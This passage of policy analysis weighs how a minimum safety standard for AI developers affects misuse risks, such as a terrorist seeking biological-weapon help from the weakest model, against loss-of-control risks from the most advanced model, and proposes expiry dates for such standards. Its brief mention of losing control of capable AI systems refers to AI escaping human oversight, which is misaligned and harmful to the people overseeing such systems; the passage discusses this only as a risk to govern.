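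Some dangers, however, depend on a single developer's score rather than the total. If a terrorist can choose which model to ask for help with a biological weapon, protection depends on the developer with the lowest score, and raising that score from 1 to 2 helps a great deal. For dangers that come from the most advanced model, such as loss of control, a drop from 5 to 3 at the leading company could matter more than any change among the lowest scorers. A low minimum standard is therefore a better trade-off for preventing misuse than for keeping control of the most capable systems.

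The risk is smaller if governments can still require more and the standard expires on a fixed date unless its authors renew it. An expiry date would also give companies that like the existing text a reason to help a slow committee revise it, since they would otherwise lose it.
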